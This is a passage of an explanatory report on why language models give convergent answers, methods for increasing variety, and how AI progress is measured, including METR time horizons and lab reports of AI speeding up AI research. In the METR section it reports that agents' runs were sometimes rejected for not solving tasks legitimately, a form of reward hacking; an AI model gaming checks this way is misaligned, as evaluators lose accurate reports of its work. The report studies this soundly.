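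*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that models learn their most common answers from the text they are trained on before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only reveals them. The researchers fine-tuned a small base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it a format. None of these metaphors was about time or mentioned a river, but the model still tended to compare time to a river. The researchers then added an example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up this comparison and wrote about rivers 48% of the time. Five to seven copies of an implausible example like this were needed to change the model's usual answer.

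The census supports this account. When Parikh had one base model choose among the most popular answers, the model already ranked the overall favorite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning raised how often it gave the favorite as its own answer from 23% to 54%, and the later training stages raised this only to 57%.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The training data may explain some of the disagreement, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same methods produced different amounts of diversity with different data. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the chat format's hidden markers,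 which separate a user's message from the model's reply, also narrow the range of answers.

Shared training data would help explain why different companies' models agree. The typicality formula strengthens a model's existing preferences, so two models will converge only if they started with the same most likely answer. But word frequency alone doesn't predict that answer. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot makes up 92% of the vegetables in the census and potato less than 1%. If models chose answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would average 12% of the total instead of the observed 63%.

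Models may also learn habits from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but couldn't test it, because companies keep their training data private. In one open dataset, Parikh found that an artificial random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The base model never chose that word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning on a collection that included this dataset, it chose it 14% of the time. Later training reduced the share to 2%. The link between the dataset and the model's choice is only a correlation. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) similarly traces a recurring story to training documents.

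A combination of three causes best fits the evidence. Models learn to favor similar answers from similar text, supervised fine-tuning makes them give those answers much more often, and raters' preference for familiar answers can strengthen the effect. The studies of training stages all used open models, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes in products such as Claude or ChatGPT.

### Asking for several answers

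To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues propose that instead of requesting one joke, users ask for five jokes with a probability for each. They call this method verbalized sampling. If a model responds to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, it should respond to a request for a distribution of jokes with a typical distribution, which contains more variety. Users can also ask for only answers with a probability below 10%.

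The method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In a separate test, people rated how different pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five produced nearly all the improvement. Including probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. On simple factual questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that including them could reduce how many correct answers a model gave. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the correct ones without probabilities and 87% with them.

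The method reduced the quality of smaller models' writing more than that of larger models. Two variants, one adding step-by-step reasoning and the other several rounds of requests, improved the quality of larger models' writing. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality, and LLM judges have a poor record with creative writing. The user also has to read five answers and pick one.

### Temperature, context and training

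Raising the temperature can make answers more varied, but it acts on one token at a time, so it also makes odd words and broken sentences more likely. If the model chose among whole answers, a temperature of 2 would exactly cancel an exponent of 2. Raising the temperature would also weaken the preference for good answers. In Zhang's tests on poems, verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than temperature alone, and the two worked well together.

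Even when Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with a sampling method designed for variety, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Many users also can't change the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

Changing the prompt has mixed results. Schaeffer's team told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. The answers spread out more than three times as widely on one embedding measure, and among answers that the labeling model could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody checked the quality of the answers. General requests for originality can also lead models to the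 same few answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

Putting different facts in each prompt may vary the answers more than repeating the same request for creativity, because the facts change which answers are likely. One sentence about societal problems moved nearly all of Fujimura's research questions to a new subject, though this was not a controlled test. Switching between models also helps. In Davey's study, it closed about half the gap in variety between one model's repeated answers and answers from different people.

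Developers can train for variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or reward novelty and surprise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for a given task and that fine-tuning can make models more or less varied. Another option is to increase b, which lowers the exponent in the formula, but b also appears in the quality term, so the model would learn less from good ratings.

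Too much variety can lead to invalid answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers in the census, but when Parikh checked 22 that no other model had given, only 15 were valid, and the invalid ones included "barometer" as a type of weather.

### Why more variety doesn't fix a weak plot

The typicality formula describes how a model chooses among answers it could already give. If all of its likely plots are weak, making their probabilities more equal will produce a wider range of weak plots. The formula also doesn't explain why a model's story ignores a character's earlier injury or leaves a mystery unresolved, because a story can have these problems even if it resembles no other.

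Zhang's team asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, all three examples were about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. These openings are much more varied, but that doesn't guarantee that the rest of each story is good.

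## How fast the results are improving

Measuring a rate of improvement requires measuring the same thing at two dates. This is easy with a test score or a price, but a percentage improvement in the quality of a plot has no clear meaning. One substitute is to ask judges to choose between stories by an old model and a new one. If they choose the new model's story 60% of the time, that gives a margin of improvement without scoring either story. Another is to express a gap in quality as a length of time. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* estimates that open-weight models typically trail the best American ones by six to 12 months.

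### The same prompt, one model after another

Most repeated tests of open-ended work cover too few models to estimate a rate of improvement. Mollick gave the harbor-town prompt to a year's worth of models, but the main change he reports is that only the newest one produced a town that evolves. In Google's study of generated web pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro already made no errors, so error counts can't measure any later improvement in the pages.

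Players' ratings of generated games have more room to improve. On the challenge tasks in *AAAWorld*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, so the gain took under three months, though some of it could be chance.

For writing, the professional judges on Surge AI's leaderboard put GPT-5.6 Sol 23 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Under the standard Elo formula, this means they would prefer the newer model's work about 53% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash is nine points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, or about 51%. These gains are small, but companies release models every few months. After three gains of 23 points in a row, judges would prefer the newest model's work to the original model's about 60% of the time.

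We can't tell from the data whether games are improving faster than prose, because the players' scale and Elo use different units and the two tests cover different models. A fair comparison would have players judge games and professional writers judge prose by each company's newest model and its model from a year earlier, without telling them which was which, and then compare the newer models' win rates in games and prose.

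Improvement isn't always steady. On the 15 scientific follow-up papers, Claude Opus 5 passed fewer integrity items than Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 passed far more than both.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known measure of progress is what METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calls the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs.

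METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers examine runs that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is:

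chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model will complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a nine-hour run like the one that produced Concord could correspond to a much longer human task. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

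The newsletter Understanding AI lists these approximate horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when models succeeded at fewer than 10% of the tasks that took people more than about four hours. Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 completed about half the tasks that took people about 12 hours.

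A doubling time converts into yearly growth as follows:

growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

METR's original estimate, a doubling every seven months, equals growth of about 3.3-fold a year (2^1.71). Doubling every four months equals 8-fold growth a year (2^3). In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the fit as of October was 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or about 7-fold a year, with a range from 5 to 11.

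These figures are based on little evidence about the best models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. According to Metavert, reviewers of tasks this long rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes, because the agents had not solved the task legitimately. A correction reduced Opus 4.6's figure from about 14.5 hours to 12.

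Extending the 129-day trend from February to December 2026 would give a horizon of about 60 hours. The current tasks can't test that prediction, and METR's published list doesn't include the newest models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). The October fit shows no slowdown, but without the newest models it could hardly show a recent one.

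### Why task suites favor verifiable work

A single evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Experts can't read that many, so METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can score. METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which usually depends on other people and on knowledge that isn't in the instructions.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. In one small trial on real software projects (METR, 2025), an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR did find similar exponential trends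 in several other fields, although the time horizons were very different.

Applying the method to fiction would give a meaningless result if the test only required a finished manuscript. A person may need a year to write a novel, and an agent can write 100,000 words in much less time, so today's models would get a horizon of a year. A meaningful test would measure the length at which readers, not knowing which story is which, prefer the model's story to a person's half the time, but that would require reading a great many complete novels.

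### Reports from inside the laboratories

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own research, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes estimates of how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes them:

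| Human time for the task | Completed in March | Completed in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves a finished model to users.

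METR's curve allows a rough comparison with time horizons. Rearranged, it gives:

h = t × odds^(1/k), where odds = successes / failures

This calculation assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks. In March, the odds were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so k was about 1 and the horizon was 2.8 × 0.30 hours, or about 50 minutes. The same calculation for October gives a k of 0.66 and a horizon of about 2.2 hours.

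By this estimate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than on METR's tasks. But the horizon was far shorter than METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The messiness of real research probably explains much of that difference. Another reason is that OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's contractors start each task from scratch, so the researchers may get much more done in three hours.

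OpenAI also reported that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day in October, an elevenfold increase. As Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) pointed out about an earlier version of this number, it measures how long agents run, not what they discover. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

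The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data, including unreleased models' scores. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

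The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

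METR's confidence comes partly from evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that results from the unreleased models rule this out.

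METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the finding applies to more complex work.

A doubled pace can look small next to what employees report. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains how both figures could be right. Suppose research progress depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments:

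progress = √(labor × computing)

If computing grows no faster than before, doubling the rate at which training methods improve takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks these methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, since training compute also contributes. That would take four to nine times as much effective labor, or perhaps ten times now that the easier discoveries are gone.

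This argument concerns what the doubled pace would require, so it doesn't confirm the staff's estimate. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers can be badly calibrated.

Anthropic's public account was also more cautious than its private one. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

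Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October. The difference may be real, since the companies use different models and organize research differently. But they also measure different things, and a company can delegate far more work to agents without its models improving any faster. None of these reports measures whether models have become better at writing fiction or choosing interesting questions.

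### Mollick's growing leaps and the reply

In April, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that "the size of the leaps grows each new release cycle". This can happen even if the growth rate is constant. If a horizon doubles from three hours to six and then to 12, the second leap is twice as large in hours as the first.

A month earlier, Mollick had claimed more specifically that AI was improving exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, goes through his evidence, which included six AI images of otters on airplanes made over three years, a 15-second video, METR's graph and charts of four benchmarks. It dismisses the images and the video because nobody can say how exponential improvement would look different from steady improvement in such examples. This objection is right, and it applies equally to harbor towns.

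The reply mainly argues that an exponential curve rises without limit, but scores on all four benchmarks cannot exceed 100%. On GDPval, which compares models with human experts on professional tasks, Mollick's fitted curve was at 87% in early March. It doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the eight newest models all scored below his curve. The reply concludes that progress follows an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. Mollick had conceded in a social media post that "technically" he meant this kind of growth, but the newsletter didn't mention it.

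The reply is correct about the curves, but a flattening score doesn't show that ability is flattening. Suppose each new model triples the odds of answering a question correctly:

odds of 1, 3, 9 and 27 = scores of 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%

The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 and then to 6, although the model improves by the same factor each time. This happens on any test with a maximum score once models get most of it right. The charts are therefore poor evidence for or against exponential growth.

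A later result on a harder test did match the exponential curve. The reply estimated that Mollick's curve for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, doubled about every eight months and would reach 100% in early 2027. That implies a score of about 50% in mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 53%. One score from a different evaluator can't confirm the curve, which also has to end within months because scores can't exceed 100%.

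Mollick was still using the word "exponential" in October, in his post *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. He has also written that the jagged frontier is "much further out than it used to be", which could be true on average even if models had hardly improved at fiction. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a model's abilities separately. Repeating those measurements with each new model would show which abilities had improved.

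### What distorts comparisons over time

Attempts by newer models often cost more. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of Mollick's four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per puzzle and o3 cost $0.40. The reply suggests that higher scores come more from such spending than from more efficient models, and that METR's time horizons may be growing partly because agents run for longer. But spending 20 times as much on o3 might not have helped much, because a weaker model can get stuck or add new errors as it continues. Testing old and new models at the same range of budgets would separate the effect of spending from that of efficiency.

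Harnesses are improving too. METR chooses one for each model after a trial on a small set of tasks, which is a fair way to find out what that model can do. But if nobody retests older models with newer harnesses, some of the progress attributed to a new model may come from its harness. Changing only the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on one set of coding tasks by nearly ten points. The source of the progress matters less to someone who only wants to know what a short prompt will produce this year, because users benefit from better models and better harnesses alike.

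Refusals can make a stronger model look weaker. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its filters checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, explains that a flagged prompt got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so an evaluator who didn't check the logs could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

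How much refusals affect a score depends on how the evaluator counts them. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, the second-highest result, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When every refusal counted as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and ranked 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the test. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters brought in Opus 4.8.

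Both ways of counting are valid. The lower GPQA score reflects what a user gets without the fallback, while the results on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone are a better measure of the model itself. But Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so a trend line could rise or fall without any change in the model. This problem is especially serious for AI research, where Anthropic's limits kept Fable 5 out of the six-day tests.
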